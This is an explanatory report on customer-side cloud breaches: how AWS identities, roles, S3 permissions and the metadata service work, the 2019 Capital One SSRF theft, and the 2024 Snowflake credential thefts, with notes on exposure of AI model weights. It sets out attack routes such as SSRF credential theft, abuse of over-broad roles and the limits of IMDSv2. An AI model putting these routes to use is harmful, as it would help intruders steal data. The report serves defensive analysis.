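# Customer-side cloud breaches: misconfiguration, stolen credentials, and what they could expose at an AI lab

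## What a cloud customer controls: identities, permissions, storage and keys

A customer-side cloud breach is a theft or leak of data from rented computers and storage in which the provider's systems work as designed, but the attacker gets in through the customer's settings or with the customer's credentials. The bank Capital One lost data this way in 2019, as did many customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, in 2024. AI developers rent the same kinds of servers and storage, and some of what they keep there is worth stealing, above all the models themselves. Whether the same methods would expose it depends on how a cloud service controls access to files.

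Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. The customer protects what it puts on top, and its share depends on the service. On a rented server, the customer patches the operating system, maintains its own applications and sets the firewall. With S3, Amazon's file storage service, Amazon also runs the operating system and the platform, leaving the customer responsible for its data, the choice of encryption and the permissions. The *customer side* is everything the customer is responsible for (accounts, permissions, storage settings, keys and its own software). A *misconfiguration* is a setting within the customer's control that allows access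 the customer did not intend.

### One request for one file

Suppose an AI developer has a program that filters web text. It runs on a rented server and needs one file from a *bucket*, a named container for files in S3. Four things happen before it has the file:

1. The program signs its request with a *credential*, which is anything that proves an identity to a cloud service: a password, a key, a token or a session.
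2. S3 checks the signature.
3. AWS looks up the rules on the program's identity and the rules on the bucket.
4. If a rule allows the request and no rule forbids it, S3 returns the file.

The names here are Amazon's; Google's and Microsoft's clouds have similar parts under other names.

The identity behind a request is usually a user or a role. A *user* stands for one person or one program and can hold long-lived credentials, which are a password for a person and an *access key* for a program. An access key is a pair of strings that the program uses to sign its requests, and it works until somebody disables it. A *role* is a set of permissions that a person, a program or an outside account can take on for a limited time. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role has no password or access key of its own, and whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials for a session of up to 12 hours.

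AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* describes temporary credentials as working almost identically to long-term access keys, except that AWS stops recognising them once they expire. A stolen temporary credential therefore works for hours, while a stolen access key can still open the account years later. AWS tells customers to prefer roles, which use temporary credentials, but says that some software, such as WordPress plugins and some vendors' tools, cannot use roles and still needs access keys.

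The filtering program gets its temporary credentials from the *metadata service*, an address reachable from inside a cloud server that gives the server the credentials for its role, so nobody has to write a key into the program. AWS notes that every application on the server can request these credentials, and an attacker can trick some applications into requesting them on the attacker's behalf. This is called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request of the attacker's choosing to a place the attacker cannot reach directly. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* announced a second version of the metadata service in 2019 to address this. A caller must first open a session, using a type of request that badly configured firewalls rarely pass on, and then include the secret token it receives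 when requesting credentials. According to Amazon's own analysis, this protects against the vast majority of SSRF flaws. At launch, though, Amazon left the old version on by default alongside the new one, so the protection depended on customers turning the old one off.

The signature is hard to forge. According to AWS, the program never sends the secret half of its key. Instead, it uses the secret to derive a signing key that is good for one service, in one region, on one day, and computes a signature over the details of the request with that key. S3 repeats the computation and compares the results. It rejects a request that was altered in transit and, in most cases, one that arrives more than five minutes after its time stamp. These checks protect against eavesdroppers but not against a thief who has copied the secret, because the signature proves only that the sender holds the secret.

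The customer also sets the rules for what each identity can do. AWS's *How IAM works* explains how Identity and Access Management (IAM), the part of AWS that handles identities and permissions, applies them. AWS refuses every request by default. An "allow" in a policy overrides that refusal, and a "deny" in any policy overrides every allow. The customer can also make a rule depend on conditions such as the time or the internet address the request comes from.

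An allow can be in the identity's policy, which lists what that identity may read, or in the bucket's policy, which lists who may read the bucket. If the identity and bucket belong to the same AWS account, one allow is enough, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) confirms. An administrator who reviews only the bucket's policy can therefore miss people whose own policies give them access. If the identity and bucket belong to different accounts, AWS requires an allow from each. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request for an object operation* gives an example with three accounts, in which a user, Jill, wants to read a file that belongs to a second account and is stored in a third account's bucket. Jill's own account must allow the read, the bucket's owner must not have forbidden it, and the file's owner must have granted it.

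A role also has a *trust policy*, which specifies who may assume the role. Customers can list other companies' accounts there to give suppliers access. AWS gives the example of a customer that hires a firm to monitor its cloud spending. The customer creates a role, puts the firm's account number in the trust policy and adds an identifier, the external ID, that the firm must supply each time it assumes the role. This keeps the firm from mistakenly using one customer's role on behalf of another. Amazon does not treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can read it. An attacker who takes over the supplier's account and finds the role's name and external ID there can therefore enter the customer's account with credentials that Amazon has just issued.

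A person logging in may also have to use *multi-factor authentication* (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. AWS recommends it for all users. The filtering program uses a *machine identity*, an account for software rather than a person. It usually cannot answer an MFA prompt, so its key or token is its only proof of identity.

S3 stores the file encrypted on disk (*encryption at rest*). When it receives an authorised request, it decrypts the file and sends it in readable form.

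### Two ways to lose the file

A stranger can get the file even when every access check works as designed. In the simplest failure, the rule lets in too many people. The extreme case is a public bucket, which anyone on the internet can read without a credential because S3 is one of the few AWS services that accept some anonymous requests. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* defines "public" more broadly, counting any bucket policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values such as a named account or a network. A policy open to a very broad range of internet addresses also counts as public.

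Amazon has made this mistake harder to commit. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, every new bucket has blocked public access by default since April 2023. Customers can still switch the block off, and the change covered only new buckets. AWS also warns that the block overrides a public policy without changing it, so a customer who removes the block restores whatever public access the old policy allowed.

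Trust policies can also be too permissive. *AWS Misconfiguration Leads to Buckets of Data* (Sunkavally, 2023) describes how NodeZero, an automated testing tool made by the security firm Horizon3.ai, got into a client's account. The client had supplied its account numbers but no credentials. The tool guessed role names from a list of common ones, found a role whose trust policy admitted every AWS account, and assumed that role from an account belonging to Horizon3.ai. The role could read, change and delete files in a number of buckets, which held tens of thousands of files, some of them confidential. The test took about an hour and 35 minutes. Because this is a vendor promoting its product with one client's test, it shows that companies make this mistake but can't be used to estimate how many do.

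The other basic failure occurs when the wrong person gets a valid credential. The signature matches, the existing policies allow the request, and the log records a read by a legitimate identity. *Catalog of AWS Customer Security Incidents* (ramimac, 2021), published on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists dozens of cases, with credentials obtained from many different places. In 2016, Uber's attackers found credentials in a private code repository. Cameo, which sells video messages from celebrities, had shipped credentials inside its mobile app. At the education company Chegg, a former contractor still had a master credential that the company had shared widely. The catalogue can't be used to determine which failure is more common, because it deliberately excludes exposed buckets and includes only incidents that became public with a known cause.

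Many stolen credentials come from an *infostealer*, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from an infected computer. *The silent heist* (2024), an advisory on the Australian government's cyber security site, says infostealers also take local files and browser cookies, and warns that criminals buy stolen logins to get into the systems of the victim's employer. It also says some sellers rent out the malware for a monthly fee, so the buyer needs little skill. MFA gives limited protection against this kind of theft. Users typically give the second proof only at login, and the system then accepts a cookie or token for the rest of the session, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest Over 30,000 Australian Banking Credentials* explains. A thief who copies the token can use the session without going through the MFA check.

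Misconfiguration and stolen credentials make each other worse. The damage a stolen credential can do depends on how much its owner may read. In the Capital One case, ramimac lists a role with too many permissions as what turned the attacker's initial access into a mass theft.

Attackers also get in through flaws in the software that customers run, and the balance between routes can shift quickly. Google Cloud's twice-yearly *Cloud Threat Horizons* report attributes 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or absent credentials and 29.4% to misconfiguration. For the second half, the report puts misconfiguration at 21%, and TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting* cites the report's figure of 44.5% for software flaws. Google Cloud places those flaws in its customers' environments, so they are still customer-side. These figures cover one provider's cases, and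 "weak or absent" describes passwords that someone could guess or that nobody set, which is a different problem from the theft of good credentials.

### What an AI developer keeps in the cloud

Developers arrange their storage differently, but anyone who trains and serves a large model ends up with roughly the same contents.

| Stored item | What it is | Who and what must read it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | Web pages, licensed text, code, images | Collection and filtering programs; data engineers |
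| Filtered training data | The cleaned and sorted version that goes into training | Training programs; researchers who study the data |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of a model during training, often with extra data needed to resume | The training program after a crash; testing programs; researchers |
| Final weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model | Servers that answer users; testing and fine-tuning programs; some engineers |
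| Code | Software for training, serving and internal tools | Most technical staff; programs that build and test software |
| Logs | Records of requests and errors, sometimes with users' text | Monitoring programs; engineers on call; security staff |
| Secrets | Passwords, access keys and tokens for other systems | Each program that must log in somewhere; administrators |

The *weights* are the main target for most thieves, since whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere. A developer cannot block all access to them, because every server that answers users needs a copy in memory and has a machine identity with permission to fetch one. Checkpoints from late in training can be nearly as valuable. Researchers need them for daily work, so more people may have read access to them than to the final weights.

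Secrets, such as access keys, can give access to everything else in the table. They also tend to end up in code and logs, where far more people can read them, and several of ramimac's cases began that way. A developer can slow the *exfiltration* of weights, meaning their copying out of the owner's environment without permission, with an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data can leave an environment in a given time. This works because weights are big files, but it wouldn't stop the theft of an access key, which is a line of text and would fit under any practical cap.

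### Kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

Court and regulatory records give the most detail on how an attacker got in, but they cover only cases that somebody detected and pursued, and lawyers select the facts that bear on guilt or liability. Investigators' reports come from firms that victims or providers hire. These firms can compare many victims, though they see only their own clients and usually have a service to sell. Internet scans for open buckets and leaked keys give some idea of how common exposure is, but they miss whatever the researchers did not think to look for and rarely reveal whether anyone took the data. Researchers also set up decoy buckets and keys and record who tries to use them. The decoys attract real attackers, but mostly those who search indiscriminately, and a patient attacker targeting one company may never touch them. Analysis of designs, like the walk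 through S3 above, establishes what an attacker could do if the system works as its maker describes, but not how real customers have set it up. A company's own disclosure draws on inside knowledge, but the company decides what to admit, often before its investigation has finished. Expert threat models are the only one of these sources that directly addresses attackers nobody has caught, such as a state's intelligence service, and they rest on judgement that outsiders often cannot check.

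## Court and regulatory records: the Capital One breach of 2019

On 22 March 2019, Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle who had once worked for Amazon, copied millions of people's credit card applications from storage buckets that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank found out in July, when a stranger emailed it. Because the case led to a criminal trial, an appeal and a penalty from a bank regulator, outsiders can reconstruct the theft in more detail than most breaches.

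Some of these records have been tested more than others. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), FBI agent Joel Martini relied heavily on what Capital One told him about its own logs. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) lists what prosecutors intended to prove. A jury heard the evidence in June 2022, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals summarised it in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). All three documents give the same sequence of steps. The account of how the firewall failed comes mostly from Amazon and the press and is less certain.

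### From one server to the bank's buckets

Thompson seems to have come across Capital One in a wide search. She ran a script over millions of public internet addresses associated with AWS, according to the Ninth Circuit. According to the indictment, she was looking for servers with a misconfigured *web application firewall*, a program that sits in front of a website and is supposed to block malicious requests. The misconfiguration let outside commands reach the servers, which carried them out.

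Capital One had a firewall of this kind. Martini describes three commands, which the bank found in a file on GitHub. The first obtained credentials for a role with "WAF-Role" in its name (WAF is the usual abbreviation for this kind of firewall). The second used the role to list the bank's buckets, and the GitHub file included the names of more than 700 of them. The third copied files from only some of the listed buckets, those the role had permission to read. According to the indictment, the copies went to a server in Thompson's home.

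AWS's access checks worked as designed, since the credentials were genuine and the role had permission to read the files. Prosecutors based part of their fraud charge on this, arguing that Thompson implicitly claimed to be a user with permission to send the commands by sending them.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Someone tries to reach Capital One's data from an address belonging to IPredator, a service that hides its users' own addresses |
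| 22 March | Thompson uses the firewall's role to list the buckets several times and copy files |
| 21 April | She lists the buckets again; the GitHub file has the same time stamp |
| 26 June | Under the name "erratic", she posts a list of files she claims to have in a Slack channel |
| 17 July | An outsider emails Capital One about the GitHub file |
| 19 July | The bank confirms the intrusion |
| 29 July | The FBI arrests Thompson |

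The bank received the emailed tip 117 days after the data was copied. It confirmed the theft two days later, and its logs already held much of the evidence.

The hole in the firewall was still open in July, when Capital One tried the commands from the GitHub file and they worked. A role's credentials expire within hours, but this gave the bank little protection because anyone who could get through the firewall could request new ones. Thompson presumably did so before listing the buckets again in April.

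The GitHub file contained the server's address and working commands, so anyone who found it could have repeated the theft. Capital One attributed the suspicious connections in its logs to one person because they all involved similar unusual traffic through the firewall. This is reasonable evidence that nobody else got in, but it comes from the victim's own analysis of its logs. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, the bank also said that the government believed it had recovered the data and had no evidence that Thompson had shared it.

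Accounts of the tip differ slightly. The Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Paige Thompson*, credits a GitHub user who saw the post. The Ninth Circuit names Kat Valentine, a cybersecurity professional to whom Thompson had sent private Twitter messages in June, with links to the data and threats to distribute it. Both descriptions may fit the same person. Either way, Capital One learned of the theft because Thompson talked about it, and she had posted the file at an address containing her full name. Nothing in the record shows that the bank would otherwise have noticed, so a thief who kept quiet might have had the data for years.

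CircleID's *Woman Charged With Capital One Data Theft Affecting 106 Million* (2019) reported Capital One's estimate that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The Ninth Circuit's figure is 98 million Americans. The applications included names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. Counts of the most sensitive items vary. Martini gives about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The bank's own figures, which appear in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*, are about 140,000 and 80,000, plus a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. Capital One had encrypted some of the data or replaced it with substitute values, but it said the intruder's access had also decrypted data.

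The complaint and the indictment give the size of the theft in people and applications, not in bytes, so it is hard to judge whether an egress limit would have caught it. If each person's record took up a kilobyte, which is only a guess, the stolen data would total about 100 gigabytes, and that might not stand out in a large bank's traffic.

### What was wrong with the firewall

Neither Martini nor the indictment identifies the setting at fault. Krebs on Security (2019), a news site about computer crime, cited an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the investigation, who said the firewall was ModSecurity, an open-source program that runs alongside the Apache web server. According to the source, a misconfiguration let the intruder make the firewall relay requests to the metadata service. This is SSRF, and it ends with the firewall returning the role's credentials to the intruder.

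Amazon gave a similar explanation in an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, writing that "we believe a Server-Side Request Forgery was used", as quoted by SecureWorld. The best-known technical claim about the breach, that the attacker used SSRF, therefore rests on an anonymous source and Amazon's belief. It is probably right. Amazon's admission carries some weight because the company had good reason to play down SSRF when critics were blaming the design of its metadata service.

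It is unclear how much control the fault gave Thompson. Krebs's source describes a firewall that forwarded requests. Martini's wording, that commands could "reach and be executed by" the server, could also mean something worse, that she could run programs of her choice on it. The defence's account fits the first version better. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022) recounts her lawyers' claim that she had used a "proxy scanner" to look for open gates, and that the servers had handed over credentials automatically. A proxy is a server that passes on requests for others, and a firewall that anyone could use as a proxy would behave much as Krebs's source said. But the lawyers were arguing for dismissal and had an interest in making the intrusion sound mild.

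### Where the bank could have broken the chain

Correcting the firewall's setting would have prevented the theft by this route, because every later step needed the credentials obtained through the firewall. But relying on correct settings is a weak defence, because a bank with many servers has many chances to misconfigure one. Thompson found similar faults at many other organisations, including a company that sold protection against data threats.

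Narrowing the role's permissions would have helped more, because it limits the loss however the credentials leak. Martini reports that the role did not list buckets in the ordinary course of business, and that it opened one of the stolen data files only once between 1 January and 20 July, on the day of the theft. This suggests that the role had permissions the firewall never used. If the role had been unable to list buckets, Thompson would have had to find their names some other way. If it could list them but not read the application data, she would have obtained only the names. Martini does not reproduce the role's policy, so the record doesn't establish that the firewall needed none of these buckets, but a firewall has no obvious reason to read credit card applications. Narrow permissions would also limit the loss at an AI lab, where the same attack chain would reach whatever the exposed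 server's role could read.

Roles easily end up with more permissions than they need. When a program has too few, it stops working and somebody complains, but extra permissions don't interfere with its work, so nobody has a reason to look for them until an attacker uses them.

The trial evidence suggests that a company with a misconfigured firewall could avoid data theft if the firewall's role had little read access. According to the Ninth Circuit, Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them, copying it where the credentials permitted. If those minimums are close to the true numbers, about 85% of the organisations that lost credentials lost no stored data. Permissions may explain only part of this large gap, since she may not have tried every credential and some accounts may have held nothing she wanted.

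Capital One could also have restricted the role to requests from its own network addresses. Martini traced the commands of 22 March to IPredator and to what he believed were exit points of Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. A firewall on a rented server does not need either, and the restriction would have blocked these commands. Thompson might then have tried to send her requests through the bank's own server, but whether that was possible depends on the fault in the firewall.

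### What IMDSv2 would have blocked

The metadata service was the other place to stop the attack, but Capital One had fewer options there. Amazon released the second version, IMDSv2, in November 2019, eight months after the theft. The old version returned credentials in reply to a single request of the kind a browser sends to fetch a web page, so an attacker needed only a firewall that forwarded such requests.

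Amazon designed IMDSv2's two steps, opening a session and then presenting its token, to take advantage of the limits of typical relays. The session opens with a "put" request, a type normally used to store something, and many relays forward only plain requests. The token must go in a header, an extra labelled line in the request. Many SSRF flaws let the attacker choose a request's destination but not its type or headers.

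The service also refuses to open a session if the request carries a header that proxies commonly add to show whom they are forwarding for. By default, the reply containing the token has a network limit of one hop, so the first router beyond the server discards it. Even if stolen, the token works only on the server that opened the session.

IMDSv2 does not stop an attacker who can run programs on the server, because those programs can obtain a session token and use it to request credentials, as legitimate programs do. It also does not stop an attacker who can send requests through a relay that, unusually, forwards any type of request with any header. IMDSv2 does not protect credentials that have already left the server or limit the permissions the customer gave the role.

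IMDSv2 would probably have stopped Thompson at the first command if the firewall only relayed requests, as Krebs's source said. It wouldn't have stopped her if she could run programs on the server. The public evidence points to relaying but isn't conclusive. A role with fewer permissions would have limited the theft either way, so it was the more dependable protection.

### Alerts and the regulator's findings

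An alert on the first bucket listing would probably have come too late to save all the data. Thompson listed the buckets and copied the files on the same date, but Martini gives no times, so the bank's staff might have had hours or only minutes to respond. Still, the signal was unusually clear, because a firewall's role was doing something it did not normally do, from addresses that people use to hide their identity. Acting on it would have closed the hole in March, instead of after the bank learned about the theft through GitHub.

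The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, traced Capital One's problems to around 2015 in its *Consent Order* (2020), finding that the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving its computing to the cloud. The order also listed weak network security controls, inadequate protection against data loss and a failure to deal effectively with alerts. Internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account for some of the concerns the auditors did raise.

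These findings explain how a bank could leave such a vulnerability open for months. They are less useful for reconstructing the attack, because the order does not mention the firewall's role or the events of March 2019, and does not establish whether an alert went off on the day of the theft. The bank also agreed to the order as a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

### Amazon's share of the blame

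Wyden had written to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in early August 2019 (Asokan, 2019, *More US Lawmakers Questioning Capital One, Amazon*). Stephen Schmidt, AWS's head of security, replied on 13 August that "SSRF was not the primary factor" and that the attack had begun with the bank's misconfigured firewall. American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach* reported that he also said AWS gives customers clear guidance on protecting themselves from SSRF.

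That October, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, to investigate Amazon. According to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that its service was vulnerable, continued to sell a defective product and shared responsibility for the theft. CIO Dive reports that they cited a prominent researcher's demonstration of the problem in 2014 and the mandatory protections in Google's and Microsoft's clouds. They also cited a warning that Amazon received in August 2018. Scott Piper, a cloud security consultant, sent an earlier warning by email, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren pushes for Senate investigation of Amazon over Capital One hack*.

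Amazon called the claim baseless. Its spokesperson said that SSRF was one of many steps Thompson took after she was already inside, and that she could have used several other methods instead, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*. The FTC confirmed receiving the senators' letter and declined to comment further.

The complaint and the indictment do not describe Thompson controlling the server before she obtained the credentials. In both, she gets the credentials by sending commands through the misconfigured firewall, and the rest of the attack depends on them. If she had already controlled the server when she requested them, Amazon would be right that a better metadata service would have made little difference. Amazon may have known more than the prosecutors published, but the public record does not support its claim that other methods would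 have worked as well.

Amazon has a better case on the size of the loss, because the bank decided what the firewall's role could read, and the same SSRF attack would have yielded little with a narrow role. But the senators have a better case on the design of the metadata service, because only Amazon could change how it replied. Customers could only follow Amazon's guidance, for example by blocking programs from reaching the service. Amazon released IMDSv2 within weeks of the senators' letter, in an announcement whose title named open firewalls and SSRF. Guidance protects the customers who follow it, whereas a mandatory check, which the senators said Google and Microsoft already had, protects all customers. Amazon left the old version on by default, so customers still had to act to be protected.

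Schmidt also wrote in his letter that he was not aware of any other noteworthy compromises of AWS customers by this method, Banking Dive reported, though he allowed that there might have been small numbers that nobody had escalated to Amazon. Later evidence showed that Thompson had taken credentials from at least 200 entities. Schmidt may not have known this, because a request signed with a stolen credential looks to the provider like any other valid request, and Amazon could easily have missed thefts that its customers had missed too. He also promised that AWS would start scanning public addresses for its customers' firewalls, which is roughly how Thompson had found them.

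### The other organisations

The U.S. Attorney's Office describes seven victims besides Capital One without naming them: a state agency, a foreign telecommunications group, a public research university and four technology companies working in digital rights management, data and threat protection, call centres and higher education software. The office's later press release, *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*, names Michigan State among those she hacked. The indictment dates five of the seven intrusions, those at the telecommunications group and the four technology companies, to between 5 March and 5 April 2019. Including Capital One, she used the same technique to get into at least six organisations in about a month.

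Thompson worked alone, as far as the record shows, and had no special access to AWS. She had been a systems engineer on S3, AWS's storage service, but left more than two years before the thefts began. Her experience may well have helped her, although the method prosecutors describe used only public addresses and faults in the customers' own settings. The Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* says she built the scanning tool herself.

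The figure of 200 entities shows that Capital One was not the only organisation with the fault. It can't be used to work out how common the fault was, because the appeals court doesn't say how many organisations Thompson scanned. She scanned millions of addresses, but one organisation can have thousands of them.

She also used some of the credentials to create new servers in her victims' accounts and mine cryptocurrency on them. The victims paid for the computing and she kept the proceeds. Some of the roles she took over could therefore read data and some could start machines, and a firewall has little need to do either. The indictment dates the mining from on or before 10 March until at least 5 August 2019, a week after her arrest. If that date is right, some of the mining programs were probably still running while the Capital One case was in the news.

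### The penalty, the trial and the sentence

The OCC fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 because the bank had not assessed the risks before moving significant operations to the public cloud and had not corrected the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). The regulator gave the bank credit for notifying customers and for its remedial work. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), called the fine the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach or an alleged failure to follow the OCC's information security guidelines. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve issued a parallel order giving Capital One's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management. Capital One also reached a $190 million settlement with affected customers, which AP (2022) described as tentative at the time of the verdict.

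Before the trial, Thompson's lawyers argued that she had not acted "without authorization", as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, because the misconfigured servers had given her the credentials automatically. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in March 2022. It reasoned that only the owner of a computer or someone with similar authority can authorise access, and that being technically able to get in does not count as authorisation.

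The judge found another of her arguments more compelling. Her lawyers said that anyone with the right scanner could have entered these servers, so she was no more guilty than someone who visits a public web page. The judge called it a grey area whether entering a server is a crime if its owner meant it to be private but didn't require a login, and he didn't resolve the point. He let the charges stand because she had gone on to use credentials that belonged to others. On this reasoning, the law is clearer about stealing credentials than about entering a server that a misconfiguration left open.

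After a seven-day trial in June 2022, the jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six counts under the computer fraud law, two of them misdemeanours. It acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft. The acquittals are consistent with the Ninth Circuit's account that she never sold or distributed the data, although she researched ways to profit from it.

Federal guidelines suggested a sentence of 168 to 210 months, and the prosecutors asked for 84. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to time served (about 100 days) and five years of probation, three of them in home detention. He also ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution. He thought she had not acted maliciously and that her mental health and past trauma explained some of her behaviour. He was also concerned about how prison would treat her as a transgender woman.

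The government appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit vacated the sentence by two votes to one. The majority held that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and too little to deterring others. It also rejected his findings that she had done nothing "bad" before her arrest and that her actions had tormented her. The majority noted that she had bragged about the thefts, had encouraged others to attack vulnerable accounts, and could have reported the flaws without taking anything. Judge Jennifer Sung dissented, arguing that an appeals court should not substitute its own view of a reasonable sentence for the trial judge's.

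Lasnik then imposed essentially the same sentence again. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, he conceded that he had explained himself poorly the first time. Thompson received time served, 250 hours of community service, and five years of supervised release, including three years of home confinement. She still owes $40.7 million in restitution.

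## Investigators' reports: the 2024 thefts from Snowflake customers

The people who stole data from Snowflake's customers in 2024 used passwords that other criminals had already collected, some of them years earlier. Thompson, by contrast, had to find a faulty firewall before she could get Capital One's credentials. Most of the public evidence on how the Snowflake thefts worked comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned investigations firm that examined many of the victims while helping Snowflake respond.

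Snowflake sells a *data warehouse*, a service in which a company gathers records from its various systems so that staff can search and analyse them together. Each customer has its own area, called an instance, on servers that Snowflake controls. Each user has permission to read particular parts of the instance, according to the indictment in *United States v. Moucka & Binns* (W.D. Wash. 2024). Analysts often need to combine data from several departments, so a company has reason to give them broad access. A thief who logs in as an analyst can read whatever the analyst can. Unless the customer restricted logins to certain networks, the thief could log in from anywhere on the internet, without first getting into the company's network.

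### How Mandiant traced the thefts

In April 2024, Mandiant came across stolen database records and traced them to a Snowflake customer. It told Snowflake in May, and a programme to notify other victims followed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026). Mandiant, which calls the thieves UNC5537, published its findings on 10 June, according to the entry *UNC5537* in Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups. By then, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they might have lost data.

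Mandiant traced every incident it worked on to a customer's stolen credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). Infostealers had copied the passwords from infected computers, in some cases as early as November 2020, and the passwords still worked in 2024. Mandiant also found that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had already appeared among known stolen credentials.

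That last figure suggests that most of the victims might have found the stolen passwords before the thieves used them, if they had searched collections of stolen logins for their own accounts or paid a firm to do it. But Mandiant was looking back with a large firm's data, so a customer searching in 2023 might have found less. The other 20% or so may have come from private sales or from collections that Mandiant had not seen.

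The group seems to have chosen its target before it had the passwords. KrebsOnSecurity reported that at the end of 2023, hackers learned that many large companies were keeping huge amounts of customer data in Snowflake accounts protected by little more than a username and password. They then searched criminal markets for Snowflake logins. The dates in the indictment fit this account. The conspiracy was under way by November 2023, and the earliest break-ins listed were on about 14 April 2024. Prosecutors later put the start of the thefts in February.

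Thieves who buy passwords this way don't have to infect computers themselves. Whoever infected an employee's computer in 2020 may have wanted bank logins and copied the Snowflake password along with everything else saved in the browser. Malpedia lists six infostealers in connection with Mandiant's report (Lumma, MetaStealer, Raccoon, RedLine, RisePro and Vidar), so shutting down one malware operator would not have ended the supply. Mandiant attributed the campaign's reach to the size of this market and to passwords that customers had left unchanged for up to four years.

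In several cases, Mandiant traced the infection to a contractor's own computer, which the contractor also used for games and pirated software. A contractor may hold logins for several clients, often with an administrator's permissions, so one infected laptop can expose all of those clients. Their security teams usually can't inspect the contractor's computer, but they can require more than a password to log in and restrict where logins may come from.

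### Three missing controls

Mandiant found the same three weaknesses across the accounts the group entered. The accounts did not require MFA, their owners had not changed the stolen passwords, and the instances had no *network allow list*, which accepts logins only from addresses the customer has approved.

MFA would probably have stopped most of these thefts. A thief with a password copied in 2020 would still have needed the code from the user's phone, and any session token copied with the password would normally have expired long before 2024. MFA gives less protection against a new infection that captures a live token, and little protection to machine identities, such as a program that loads data into the warehouse every night.

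Changing a password makes every earlier copy useless. This would have been enough against a four-year-old password, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses a password the day after copying it. Fixed schedules also have a drawback, because people who must change their passwords frequently tend to make small, predictable alterations. It makes more sense to change a password as soon as it turns up in a stolen collection, though this requires someone to check those collections.

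The network allow list gets less attention than MFA, but it protects the accounts that MFA handles badly. A nightly loading program usually runs from the same few addresses, so its owner can block logins with its password from anywhere else. According to the indictment, the thieves rented servers and internet addresses from providers all over the world, and an allow list would have blocked logins from those addresses. An allow list is harder to maintain for contractors who work from home or travel, unless they connect through the client's network. An attacker who still controls an infected computer can also bypass the list by sending requests through that computer, because they would arrive from an approved address.

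Any one of these controls would have blocked a thief who had only an old password. The evidence for this is mostly how the controls work, because Mandiant's statistics on the victims can't establish it alone. If nearly all of Snowflake's customers had left MFA off, nearly all of the victims would have had it off too, whether or not it mattered. Measuring how much MFA reduced the risk would require knowing how many accounts used it and how many of those the group tried and failed to enter. A 2024 news story reposted by Vulners quotes Mandiant as writing that the group had targeted hundreds of organisations worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts failed.

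### After the login

Once inside an instance, the thieves used their own program to search it and collect information, including organisation names, user roles and internet addresses. After finding out what was there, they copied the records they wanted. The indictment gives dates for five customers, which it describes but does not name.

| Victim | Alleged access in 2024 | What the thieves obtained | What they did with it |
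|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. telecommunications company | 14 to 28 April | About 50 billion customer call and text records | Obtained a ransom on 17 May; demanded more from August to October |
| U.S. retailer | 14 April to 24 May | Names, addresses, birth dates and gift card numbers of millions of customers | Demanded a ransom in late May; posted a download link on 27 June |
| U.S. entertainment company | 14 April to 18 May | Customers' account numbers and home addresses | Offered data on hundreds of millions of customers for sale on 27 May |
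| Healthcare company | 24 May to 1 June | Names and identification numbers of over a million customers | Demanded a ransom from 11 June; offered the data for sale on 30 July |
| European company | 17 April to 8 May | Names, addresses, Social Security numbers and payroll records of employees | Opened ransom negotiations on 13 May |

The telecommunications company had very little time to react. The thieves copied call records from its instance on the first day they had access, then took more the next day and again on 24 April. An alert on an unfamiliar login could have prevented the first theft only if it had triggered an automatic block or reached someone who could act within hours. A slower response might still have protected the records they took on later visits.

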